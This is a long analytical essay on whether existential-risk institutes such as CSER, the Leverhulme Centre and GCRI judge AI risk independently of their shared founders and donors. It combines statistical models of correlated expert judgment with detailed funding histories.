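Applied to the invented institution, the 15% limit would flag the trust, Tallinn and the intermediary, but FLI would fall just below it. The trust would look like the biggest threat, since the rule is about dependence on any payer. The rules on jobs and shareholdings would be more useful because they would identify a researcher who is about to join a funder or who owns shares in an AI company. But audit rules don't cover founders or shared ideas, because auditors are supposed to learn the same standards and reach the same answers.

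An auditor also judges the client who pays for the audit, while an institute that compares nuclear war with AI is usually not judging its donors. The analogy with auditing fits best when an institute assesses an AI company that one of its donors has invested in, as Tallinn has in Anthropic.

### Galton's problem

Measuring each institution's independence separately doesn't show how much evidence a group of institutions provides together. Anthropologists faced this problem in the nineteenth century. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples. He found, for example, that 22 peoples had both the custom of husbands living with their wives' families and the custom of parents taking their names from their children, when chance might have produced 11. Tylor inferred from such patterns that the customs had causes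 that acted on all of humanity.

The statistician Francis Galton was in the audience when Tylor presented this work. In *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* (1889), Galton asked how far the peoples in the tables were independent of one another, since some might have got their customs from a common source. If the 22 peoples descended from four ancestral societies that already had both customs, Tylor had only about four independent cases, and the customs could easily have occurred together in those four by chance.

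Research institutes can inherit or borrow priorities, just as societies inherit or borrow customs. An institute inherits priorities when its founders bring them from a previous institute, and borrows them when its staff read the same books or apply to the same donors as other institutes. If twelve institutes rank AI first, each may therefore have reached that judgement independently, or eleven may have copied it from one.

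Anthropologists later tried to solve the problem by choosing societies with few links to one another. George Murdock and Douglas White divided some 1,200 peoples into about 200 groups of related cultures, then chose from different groups to build a standard sample of 186. The same method would work badly for existential-risk institutes because the field is so small. Picking one institute from each cluster of founders and donors might leave five or six, too few for a reliable average.

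A more promising approach is to count separate changes in priorities instead of institutes. FHI's turn to AI in 2011 is one event. If its former staff later set up three institutes focused mainly on AI, those three add little, because their founders already had that priority. If an institute had worked on nuclear weapons for decades and then moved into AI, that move would count as another event. Two institutes that turned to AI in 2023 could still have been reacting to ChatGPT, so their changes may have been less independent than their histories suggest.

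### The effective number of institutions

A formula shows how fast such links reduce the value of a group. Suppose each of n institutes estimates the share of effort that AI deserves. Each estimate is the right answer plus an error, all the errors have the same variance v, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the average estimate is then

v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of m fully independent estimates would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of institutions:

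m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With twelve institutes and a correlation of 0.5, m is 12/6.5, or about 1.85. Adding more institutes of the same kind hardly raises m, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 12 institutes | For 24 institutes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 24 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4 |
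| 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.92 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general result for sources that differ in quality and in how closely they are linked. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

Real institutes come in clusters, so one correlation won't fit every pair. For a simple average, the formula still works if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. For example, twelve institutes might form three clusters of four, with a correlation of 0.8 within clusters and 0.1 between them. Each institute then has three others in its own cluster and eight in different clusters, so the average correlation is (3 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.1)/11, or 0.29. The effective number is 2.9, close to the number of clusters. Adding one institute from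 a new cluster would therefore raise the effective number more than adding several from an existing one.

Nobody has measured ρ for these institutes, and an exposure share of 50% doesn't mean a correlation of 0.5. One could relate the two by assuming, for example, that each institute's error is a weighted average of a shared pull from the funders and an independent error, both with the same variance. If w is the weight on the funders' pull, the correlation is w²/(w² + (1 − w)²). A weight of 0.25 gives 0.1, and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.5. But setting w equal to the exposure share would assume that money influences judgement in proportion to its amount, which is part of what an analyst is trying to find out.

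The formula also uses the correlation between institutes' errors, but analysts can observe only their estimates. If AI is the largest risk, good institutes will tend to agree about it without copying each other. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) gives the example of two people who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly five times out of six. They must agree at least two-thirds of the time simply because both are reliable. A measure that treats all agreement as a sign of dependence would therefore understate the independence of accurate institutes.

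### When borrowed ideas still count as evidence

The formula needs a correlation, and philosophers have worked on what should go into it. The usual starting point is Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, which asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to trust. One possible clue is how many other experts side with each, but Goldman argues that a head count can mislead when those experts are not independent of one another. Suppose H is the claim that AI deserves first place among existential risks, and institutes X and Y both believe H. The strength of their joint belief as evidence is the probability that both would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that both would believe it if it were false. This ratio splits into two parts:

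[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

The second part is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so the second part equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The second part is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

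Goldman describes two ways for this to happen. Y might reach its view without relying on X, as when two laboratories run separate experiments. Or Y might start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and accept the conclusion because the objections fail. An institute that learned about AI risk from Bostrom's book could therefore still provide useful evidence, if it would probably have noticed a serious mistake in the book. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's general rule that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing, and argues that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption.

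Jennifer Lackey raised a different objection to the rule in 2013. As Barnett recounts the argument, Lackey distinguishes people who parrot a source from people who depend on it "autonomously", meaning that they judge its reliability and watch for reasons to doubt it. Lackey thinks autonomous agreement adds support even when the belief came from someone else. Barnett accepts much of this but offers a different explanation, which is that agreement adds nothing when an observer could have predicted it with certainty. A critical reader's agreement is less predictable, because the reader might have found a mistake.

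Barnett's main example is a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six. Chad checks the copied answer, has a 50% chance of catching a mistake, and never changes a correct answer. They are then twice as likely to agree when Beth is right as when she is wrong, so their agreement raises the odds that the answer is correct from 5:1 to 10:1.

| How Chad reaches the same answer | Odds that it is right | Probability |
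|---|---|---|
| Copies Beth blindly | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Copies Beth, then checks | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Works alone and is as reliable as Beth | 25 to 1 | 96% |

An outside institute that took its case for AI from the lineage and then checked it properly would be in Chad's middle position. It would still add evidence to the comparison, but less than a fully separate institute would.

Separate funding doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the same rule about its walk, which is right 90% of the time and which they always apply correctly. Even if they all discovered the rule separately, their shared verdict is no better evidence than one person's, because they will all be wrong about the same chickens. Several institutes with unrelated donors could likewise share the same errors if they all rank risks by averaging the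 same survey of experts. Intellectual sources therefore need their own entry among the five dimensions.

The problem extends to shared evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, start from an old theorem about juries. If each juror is right more than half the time, and the jurors are independent once the truth is fixed, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. But jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, and sunny weather might put them all in a forgiving mood. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore allow for "hard" problems, where shared circumstances make each juror more likely to be wrong than right. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority then approaches the chance that the problem is easy. If that chance is 70%, the majority of a million jurors will be right about 70% of the time.

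Ranking existential risks could well be a hard problem in this sense, because nobody has observed many civilizations ending and can count the causes. Researchers everywhere work from the same few near misses, the same AI systems and much the same arguments. Institutes with no ties to the lineage could therefore remove the suspicion of a founder effect and still share a mistake about AI.

Some dependence can be useful. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, points out that experts who talk to each other can combine knowledge and rule out errors that none would catch alone. Wright argues that statistical independence can't by itself make a group more reliable, and that independence is valuable because it brings more critical viewpoints to a claim. People with the same training may offer few such viewpoints, however freely they decide. On this view, an epidemiologist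 who takes money from Open Philanthropy but questions the case for prioritizing AI risk could be a better check than a philosopher with no grants who was trained on the same books as the founders.

An analyst can look for signs that an institute would have caught an error, such as publishing its own estimate of the risk, answering objections in detail, or rejecting other claims that are popular in the lineage. A change of ranking that cost the institute money would be especially good evidence, because few people would have predicted it. Exposure share matters for the same reason. If an institute would lose half its income by moving AI down its list, an observer could have predicted that AI would stay near the top, so finding it there provides little new information.

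## Two Cambridge centres with shared founders and different money

Two research centres at the University of Cambridge look like a natural experiment on the influence of donors. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began in 2012 with seed money from Tallinn, one of its three founders. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity outside the EA and rationalist lineage. The philosopher Huw Price helped start both centres, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research manager from FHI, helped plan both. If money from the EA and rationalist lineage shifts research towards AI, CSER should do more AI work than the Leverhulme centre.

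The Leverhulme centre studies only AI, while CSER also works on pandemics, climate change and volcanic eruptions. This difference is poor evidence that lineage money has no effect, because the Leverhulme centre won its grant with a proposal about AI and could hardly have spent it on anything else.

### How CSER began

Price, Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees announced CSER in November 2012, before it had offices, researchers or long-term funding. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* describes the centre as "set up with a generous donation from Jaan Tallinn".

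Price then approached FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, about applying for grants together. FHI gave CSER's launch the highest priority, and by the summer of 2013 it was lending the new centre Ó hÉigeartaigh, a manager at FHI, who agreed to run CSER's activities for six to twelve months under the founders' guidance. Tallinn's donation paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and work on grant applications. It also paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, which gave FHI the money to hire part-time cover.

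MIRI also helped. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, for advice and an offer of volunteers. Within a year of the announcement, CSER therefore had ties to the lineage through a founder, its funding and its manager.

CSER did very little research at that stage. According to its *About us* page, the first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, so for almost three years Tallinn's money mostly paid for events and fundraising. When a reader asked why the organisers didn't fund the centre themselves, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Price and Rees weren't rich enough and that Tallinn was already funding MIRI, FHI and others. He added that a centre with outside funding, particularly from respected academic bodies, "probably looks more reputable" than one funded by its organisers.

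### Two failed bids for public money

CSER's first big funding application shows why that reputation can mislead. In January 2013 the Cambridge and Oxford groups asked the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research, to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were co-investigators.

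The application got through two rounds and failed in the last, although reviewers had ranked it highly. Ó hÉigeartaigh called it a long shot because it asked for a lot of money for a subject that wasn't a traditional academic discipline. An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council ended the same way.

If the European bid had succeeded, European taxpayers would have provided most of CSER's income, and its exposure share would have been close to zero. But Bostrom would still have helped direct its first research programme, so an analyst who sorted institutions by their funding would have made a bad mistake by putting CSER among the outsiders.

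After these failures, CSER relied on private donors for longer than it had hoped. It announced two new donors to build on Tallinn's seed money. Matt Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers charity. Victoria Elenowitz ran an investment fund in New York and had worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. Only Wage had an evident connection to the lineage.

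### Income from 2015 onwards

The first postdoctoral researchers arrived within weeks of the start of a large grant from Templeton World Charity Foundation. *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* describes the funded project, which Price led at CSER from October 2015 to September 2018. Its summary warns that biotechnology and similar advances could put catastrophic power in a few human hands, and that AI "might take it out of our hands altogether". Tallinn draws much the same contrast between the two technologies. This case for worrying about AI would have been familiar to any reader of Bostrom, even though the money came from outside the lineage.

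A second grant from the same foundation put less weight on AI. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* records $1,606,435 for a project that Rees directed from December 2019 to November 2022. It lists pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI as examples of global risks, and proposes to study such risks together because they interact. The change may reflect Rees's interests, the foundation's, or what CSER's researchers had learned in the meantime.

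CSER also won a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity, for 2019 to 2024, and other donors gave matching funds. CSER's *Fundraising Success* says this funding marked CSER's change from a "start-up" to an established part of the university. It thanks ten donors by name but gives no amounts. Besides the Isaac Newton Trust and Templeton, they include the Grantham, Blavatnik Family and Hauser-Raspe foundations, the investment firm Ahren Innovation Capital, and Luke Ding, an individual donor.

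The other three are FLI, BERI and SFF, which all have ties to Tallinn. Counting them as one would cut the list from ten donors to eight.

The grants with known amounts from 2019 onwards are these:

| Donor | Years | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | 2019–2022 | $1,606,435 | Research on global risks as a group |
| SFF | 2019 | $90,000 | General support |
| Tallinn, through SFF | 2020–2021 | $57,000 | BERI's collaboration with CSER |
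| Tallinn, through SFF | 2021 | $145,000 | General support |
| FLI | 2023 | $1,000,000 | General work, including the director's post |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund grants total $292,000, which is 15% of the total if the Templeton grant is the only other income counted. Including the FLI grant raises the lineage's share to 45%. Neither figure is CSER's true exposure share, because both leave out the Isaac Newton Trust and most of the matching donors. If they gave $3 million over the same years, for example, the 45% would fall to about 22%. Including FLI's earlier gift, which CSER thanked it for in 2019, would raise the share again.

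So one grant can change the picture a good deal, and this one paid for the most important job at the centre. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) explains that FLI funded the next director's post for a full five years, and that CSER could not have recruited a director without that support. By then most of FLI's work concerned AI. A donor trying to turn CSER into an AI institute might have been expected to want an AI researcher as director.

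The job went to Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University who had run a research programme on the history of planetary threats, including nuclear war (CSER 2023). FLI also praises CSER's papers on catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions, two of its 24 publications in 2022, in its description of the grant. This is decent evidence that FLI did not use the grant to narrow CSER's work to AI, although donors can have expectations they don't make public.

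About a year and a half into the five years, Connelly left to lead AI initiatives at Columbia. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)*, an advertisement from late 2024, offers the successor only one year, starting in January 2025. A permanent post would depend on the success of a new master's course in global risk and resilience. If the course covers its costs, student fees could give the centre some income that no donor controls. In the meantime, the advertisement lists fundraising among the director's main duties.

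Tallinn's recent money for Cambridge has gone to narrower work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to CSER itself after 2021, including in the 2025 and 2026 rounds. In 2024, however, Tallinn gave $280,000 to the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, which CSER runs jointly with the Leverhulme centre and which Ó hÉigeartaigh leads. Tallinn also gave $16,000 to Haydn Belfield, a project manager at CSER, to study how to govern dangerous technologies, including AI.

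The $280,000 is labelled general support, but it has the same effect as a grant to CSER earmarked for AI, because the programme that received it studies only AI. Tallinn had supported CSER as a whole in 2019 and 2021, when its researchers could have spent the money on any risk.

### Grants that look like Open Philanthropy money for CSER

Open Philanthropy appears never to have funded CSER directly. It has funded several nearby projects with such similar names and addresses that an analyst could easily mistake them for CSER's.

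Much of the confusion comes from Cambridge in America, a charity that receives American donations for the university. It handled SFF's grants to CSER in late 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy used the same charity to give $250,000 over four years for machine learning research by David Krueger, a Cambridge professor. It also used the charity for *Cambridge in America Data Science Benchmark*, a $517,693 grant to test how well AI agents do data science. Good Ventures' *Cambridge in America* dates that grant to July 2024.

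Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* reports a further grant of £661,720, or about $822,620, to a separate organization that trains students in Cambridge to work on existential risk. The three grants total $1.59 million. Anyone who attributed them to CSER would wrongly credit it with an Open Philanthropy contribution almost as large as Templeton's second grant.

CSER has personal links to some of this money. Its staff list includes Krueger and José Hernández-Orallo, one of the three leaders of the benchmark project, as research affiliates. Affiliates can bring ideas and contacts to a centre without bringing it any of their grant money. These links therefore belong under staff careers in the list of five connections, and it would be wrong to count the grants as CSER's income.

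A small amount of Open Philanthropy money may have reached CSER researchers through the Long-Term Future Fund, which Open Philanthropy helped to finance. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $6,917 for a research assistant to Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, who wanted to apply the lessons of COVID-19 to other global catastrophes. A few thousand dollars of that could have come from Open Philanthropy.

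In the same round of grants, the fund and SFF, apparently separate donors, agreed in advance how to share the cost of supporting Krueger's new AI safety laboratory. The fund gave the laboratory up to $200,000, and the first $120,000 of any SFF award to Krueger would go back to the fund. SFF's table lists $1 million from Tallinn for Krueger's group that year, more than three times everything it lists for CSER.

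Adam Gleave, the fund manager who assessed the application, wrote that effective altruism had influenced a large fraction of the people working on AI safety. Gleave hoped the laboratory would reach others, because at Cambridge it could attract students with little previous exposure to the subject and change how senior researchers thought. There was nothing underhand about this plan, but if it worked, some Cambridge scientists with no visible link to the lineage would have started to worry about AI partly because a lineage fund had paid for a laboratory there. In any later comparison, their concern would appear independent of the lineage.

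### How the Leverhulme centre came to study AI

The University of Cambridge (2015) describes the new centre as a response to the Leverhulme Trust's call for "bold, disruptive thinking". The applicants, not the Trust, proposed AI as the subject. Price became director. The University credits Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, with helping to develop the proposal. He said the new centre would build on CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI and place it in a broader context.

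CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) confirms that the proposal came from CSER and the Cambridge humanities centre that hosted it, and that the new centre would be a separate institution. In later descriptions of CSER's role, its *About us* says it "launched" the new centre, while *Support us* says only that it helped to establish it. The second description is fairer, given where the £10 million came from.

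The lineage had other ties to the project. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) names FHI as a partner and quotes Bostrom on the launch. Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh were also leading a third body, the Strategic AI Research Centre, which spanned Oxford and Cambridge and had just won funding from FLI's grants programme. At the end of 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh was involved in three overlapping centres with three different main donors.

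The Leverhulme centre's agenda was wider than the lineage's usual interests. Price counts ten projects in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. One concerned aligning AI reliably with human values, a central problem for Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Others dealt with fairness in machine learning, AI and democracy, and the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Many of these subjects belong to AI ethics rather than AI safety.

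Price says the core grant lasts ten years from the launch in October 2016. Unless the Trust has extended it, the money will have run out around the autumn of 2026, when donors interested in AI have far more to give. Until then, lineage money had been a small part of the centre's support. The centre shared Tallinn's $280,000 for the joint programme and possibly the funding for the data science benchmark, which Open Philanthropy does not assign to either centre. FHI has closed, and the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* now lists partners only at Imperial College London and Berkeley.

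### Why the obvious comparison fails

The Leverhulme centre's AI share is 100% because of what it promised the Trust. The share would have stayed the same even if its researchers had come to believe that pandemics were a greater danger. CSER's researchers could choose how to divide their time among several risks, so the two shares don't measure the same thing.

The choice of subject in 2015 is more informative. A funder with no known stake in the matter asked for bold ideas, and people from CSER proposed AI, though they could have proposed engineered pandemics or existential risk in general. This suggests that the founders and their manager already gave AI special weight and did not need lineage money to act on it.

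They also had practical reasons to pick AI. Two research councils had recently turned down proposals about existential risk as a whole. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and in early 2015 CSER helped to organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter on AI safety signed by thousands of researchers. An applicant might have chosen AI that year for these reasons without thinking it the greatest danger.

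The broad proposals failed, while the AI proposal won £10 million from a charity that the movement does not control. These outcomes hint that mainstream funders can push a field towards AI too, perhaps because AI fits existing university departments better than human extinction does. Critics tend to leave out this possibility, but three applications to three different funders are far too few to establish it, and the last one also benefited from two more years of public interest in AI.

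The two centres could support a narrower test of whether money changed the kind of AI research people did. An analyst could classify the Leverhulme centre's papers by whether they deal with extreme risks or with other effects of AI, then check whether the group on extreme risks grew after Tallinn's 2024 grant to the joint programme. The test wouldn't show whether AI deserved more attention than nuclear war.

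### How independent CSER is

The best argument for CSER's independence is that at least one of its founders, Rees, came to worry about humanity's survival by a route other than FHI. By CSER's own account, he was warning at the start of the century, before FHI existed, that a single species now held the planet's future in its hands.

Rees was concerned about human power over the planet in general, so his concern is good independent evidence that existential risks deserve study, but weaker evidence that AI comes first. Tallinn had the clearest view about AI of the founders, and he got it from reading Yudkowsky.

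University control gives CSER some protection from its donors. Cambridge employs the staff, and applications for the director's job go to the university, not a funder. Tallinn sits on the advisory board, which had 15 members while Connelly was director. They included Rees, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and people from well outside the lineage, such as Des Browne, a former British defence secretary. An advisory board can't order anyone to study AI, but a centre that depends on renewable grants will probably listen to a member who has provided some of them.

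Not all staff have shared the lineage's views. Luke Kemp, a former research associate, co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, a paper critical of the field whose reception became a dispute about donors. Ó hÉigeartaigh's career suggests that he did share those views. He moved from FHI to the leadership of CSER and then to the joint AI programme. *New CSER Director Prof Matthew Connelly* describes him as interim director until 2023, with plans to focus on AI governance and safety afterwards.

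Since 2023 CSER has also been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Leverhulme centre and a Centre for Human-inspired AI. The other two centres are devoted to AI, and shared teaching, seminars and colleagues may pull CSER towards AI too, whatever its donors want. Belonging to the same institute also makes CSER and the Leverhulme centre less useful as separate cases. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, which is only a guess, the formula for the effective number of institutions would give 2/1.8, or about 1.1.

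CSER's mixed income protects it from dependence on one person, but doesn't guarantee that its priorities follow only from the evidence, because the other donors have interests too. The Grantham Foundation, for example, exists to protect the environment. If its money paid for climate research, the share of CSER's work devoted to AI would fall, and that would be as much a donor effect as any increase from a Tallinn grant. The environmental money would then hide some of the effect of the AI money.

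CSER fits poorly in the outside group in the simple test, since a co-founder and the first manager came from the lineage. It isn't a typical insider either. Including it among the insiders would lower their average AI share and weaken the apparent founder effect. An analyst should report the result with CSER in each group and with CSER left out.

### When a founder is also a donor

Tallinn's two roles raise a problem that better accounts would not solve. Suppose F is 1 if Tallinn co-founded an institution and 0 if he did not, M is his yearly giving to it in units of $100,000, and A is its AI share. If the effects simply add up, then

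A = a + bF + cM

Here a is the AI share the institution would have had without Tallinn, b is the effect of his part in founding it, and c is the effect of each $100,000. At CSER, F has been 1 from the first day, so the equation becomes

A = (a + b) + cM

Changes in Tallinn's giving could reveal c, but nothing that happens inside CSER can separate a from b. If the AI share had been 40% when Tallinn gave $200,000 a year and had fallen to 30% when he stopped, with nothing else changing, each $100,000 a year would have added five percentage points. The remaining 30% might be the lasting result of Tallinn's influence on the original plan, or what Rees and Price would have done without him.

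Even the estimate of c would be unreliable, because Tallinn's giving may have followed the work he liked. He gave CSER no grants through SFF after 2021, then funded the AI programme in 2024. If his grants and CSER's AI share both fell, the loss of funding could have reduced the research, or Tallinn could have given less because he had lost interest in it.

Separating a from b requires similar institutions that Tallinn did not help to found. FLI is unsuitable because he co-founded and funded it too. The Leverhulme centre had much the same people as CSER and Tallinn was not a founder, but its AI share was fixed in advance. A better candidate would be a small institute that chose which risks to study before Tallinn gave it any money. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, comes closer to this.

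## The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and donations earmarked for AI

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank, in 2011. It studies events that could badly damage civilization worldwide, whether or not they would end it. According to GCRI, the founders met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the leading professional society for people who study risk of any kind.

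This makes GCRI a better outside case than CSER. Risk analysis developed partly in the nuclear power industry, long before FHI or LessWrong existed, and Baum's doctoral thesis was on climate policy. GCRI's staff could also shift their effort between risks, which the Leverhulme centre's researchers couldn't do. GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) lists seven topics, including nuclear war, nanotechnology, AI and the prospects of survivors after a catastrophe. That list predates GCRI's first grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

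### Ties to the lineage

GCRI soon became part of the same small community as FHI. In notes of a conversation with an FHI researcher, Open Philanthropy (2013) listed both, along with CSER, in the community that explicitly worked on existential risk. GiveWell looked for people who compare catastrophic risks and found that most had links to effective altruism. It published its conversations with two such people, one of whom was Baum. If GiveWell was right, few people outside effective altruism rank these risks.

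Besides sitting on CSER's advisory board, Baum gave career advice for 80,000 Hours in 2018. Barrett's ties are harder to trace. In 2021 he began urging the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to cover catastrophic risks in its guidance on managing AI. He then won more funding and did the work through posts at a cybersecurity centre in Berkeley and at BERI, the charity that supplied SFF's first money. GCRI thanked Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for an "instrumental role" in this. GCRI counted the outreach among its achievements, but the money that later paid for it might not appear in GCRI's accounts.

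GCRI has also criticized some of the lineage's ideas. Its 2022 review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, praised the scholarship but objected to its focus on only the most extreme catastrophes and to Ord's confidence in civilization's resilience. In 2024 Baum published a seven-part framework for judging whether large language models could take over the world, and found that the models of the time fell short on every part.

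### Two kinds of money

Before 2019, GCRI had never raised more than about $200,000 in a year. Then an individual donor, Gordon Irlam, gave $250,000 for research and outreach on AI. Most of it paid for work by Baum and Robert de Neufville, GCRI's communications director, during 2019. GCRI named six projects that the gift would fund, including projects on the corporate governance of AI, its military uses, and whether AI ethics favours humans too much over other beings.

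Irlam gave $200,000 for AI work in 2021, according to GCRI's *February Newsletter*, which also mentions a gift for 2020 but doesn't give the amount. In *December Newsletter*, Fitzgerald (2021) announced another $200,000 for 2022.

Tallinn's money was not earmarked for any subject. In the first half of 2020, GCRI received $140,000 for general support through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Baum's *GCRI Receives $140,000 for General Support* credits $90,000 of this to Tallinn and $50,000 to Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. SFF lists grants to GCRI in seven rounds between 2019 and 2024, totaling $555,000 and all for general support, and none in 2025 or 2026.

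| Year | GCRI's budget | Irlam's gift, for AI | Grants through SFF, for any work | Publications on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $140,000 | None | None | 2 of 6 |
| 2019 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $90,000 | 1 of 5 |
| 2020 | $300,000 | Amount unstated | $349,000 | 3 of 7 |
| 2021 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $48,000 | 9 of 9 |
| 2022 | $350,000 | $200,000 | $15,000 | 0 of 9 |
| 2024 | Unstated | Unstated | $53,000 | 2 of 5 |

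GCRI's approximate budgets for 2019 to 2022 add up to $1.3 million. Irlam's known gifts equal half of that, even without the one for 2020, and grants from Tallinn and SFF's own account equal about 35%. Neither figure is a true share of income, because GCRI was also building up reserves. The 35% also leaves out any money that FLI or Open Philanthropy gave directly.

Irlam isn't one of the three funders, so an exposure share limited to them would include the 35% that GCRI could spend on any risk but leave out the 50% that it had to spend on AI. This is a serious fault if the aim is to find out whether donors pushed an institute towards AI.

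Adding Irlam to the list would fix the problem for GCRI but not for other institutes whose private donors are missing from it. It would be better to also record the share of each institute's income earmarked for AI, whoever the donor is. For GCRI in 2021, Irlam's gift alone would put that share at around 50% of the budget.

Irlam may also be connected to the lineage through ideas. Explaining the gift for 2021, he wrote that research on "technical AGI alignment" wasn't enough, because somebody must then put any successful scheme into practice. He was starting from the problem as Bostrom and Yudkowsky framed it. But many people were using this vocabulary by 2021, so it is weak evidence of where his concern came from.

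The exposure share excludes McCaleb's $50,000 because the money wasn't Tallinn's. But his grant depended on the same judgement as Tallinn's, since SFF's evaluators recommended both in the same round.

### What GCRI published

GCRI openly named a donor as the reason for its focus on AI, which institutes rarely do. In GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), Baum wrote that research had "concentrated heavily on AI, thanks to funding from Gordon Irlam". All nine of the year's publications concerned AI.

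The next year's publications complicate the impression that a donor was buying GCRI's agenda. GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) again describes research "focused heavily" on AI thanks to Irlam, but none of the nine publications it lists is mainly about AI. They cover volcanoes and asteroids, refuges from pandemics, climate change, the settlement of space and the risk of nuclear war over Ukraine.

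Part of the explanation is that papers take a long time to appear. Three of the 2021 publications, on corporate governance, collective action and the moral standing of nonhumans, match projects that Irlam had funded for 2019. In 2019, AI was GCRI's "primary focus" because most of its funding was for AI, but only one of the five publications in GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) dealt with the subject. Many of that year's papers were still in peer review. An analyst who matched each year's grants to the same year's papers would see the number of AI papers fall from two to one and wrongly conclude that Irlam's first gift had reduced GCRI's interest in the subject.

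Allowing for a year's delay, the AI share of publications rose from 27% (3 of 11) in 2018 and 2019 to 48% (12 of 25) in 2020 to 2022. That is the direction critics of donor influence would expect, but the numbers are tiny. If 11 of the 36 publications were chosen at random for the earlier period, three or fewer would be on AI about 21% of the time. The true probability of such a chance result is higher, because papers from one project tend to come out together, as they did in 2021.

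The earlier period is also a flawed baseline. GCRI wrote in 2018 that its recent funding had already been mainly for AI, but it didn't name the donors. A count of papers also excludes GCRI's largest outreach effort that year, which was on AI and national security and included discussions with senior congressional staff. The AI share of staff time in 2018 could have been well above the 33% implied by the papers.

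By 2024 GCRI's research again covered a broad range of topics. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists a survey of 168 experts on the origin of COVID-19, a paper on climate change as a catastrophic risk, a philosophical paper on the value of diversity, and two papers on AI. One AI paper, by Baum, was about takeover by language models, and the other was about how people could manipulate a society's values to bias the AI systems that follow those values.

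### Did Irlam change the agenda?

There is good evidence that Irlam's money affected what GCRI did. At the end of 2018, Baum wrote that GCRI's mix of work for the coming year would depend largely on funding. In 2019 GCRI did no work on nanotechnology or the aftermath of catastrophes, though it still considered both important. It most wanted money for comparing risks and setting priorities among them, but found that donors usually preferred to fund work on a single risk.

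Besides research, Irlam also paid for GCRI's 2020 programme of advice for newcomers to the field. GCRI noted that the programme's first round focused on AI projects he was supporting. People who came to a general institute for guidance therefore did so when it had mostly AI work to offer them.

Andrea Owe was an environmental and space ethicist when GCRI hired her in early 2021 to lead a project on AI ethics. All three of her publications that year concerned AI and nonhumans. Her 2022 work included an argument for spreading thriving ecosystems through the universe and a survey of the value of nonhuman things, both much closer to her earlier interests. She left GCRI at the end of that year.

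Still, Baum didn't need Irlam's money to become interested in AI. Baum (2026) dates the AI research to 2011 and lists a paper from that year on when experts expected human-level AI. A survey of projects trying to build AGI and a model of how superintelligence could cause a catastrophe followed in 2017. Several of the projects that Irlam funded extended earlier GCRI work, and in 2018 Baum said he was "happy to work on" AI and had many good opportunities to do so.

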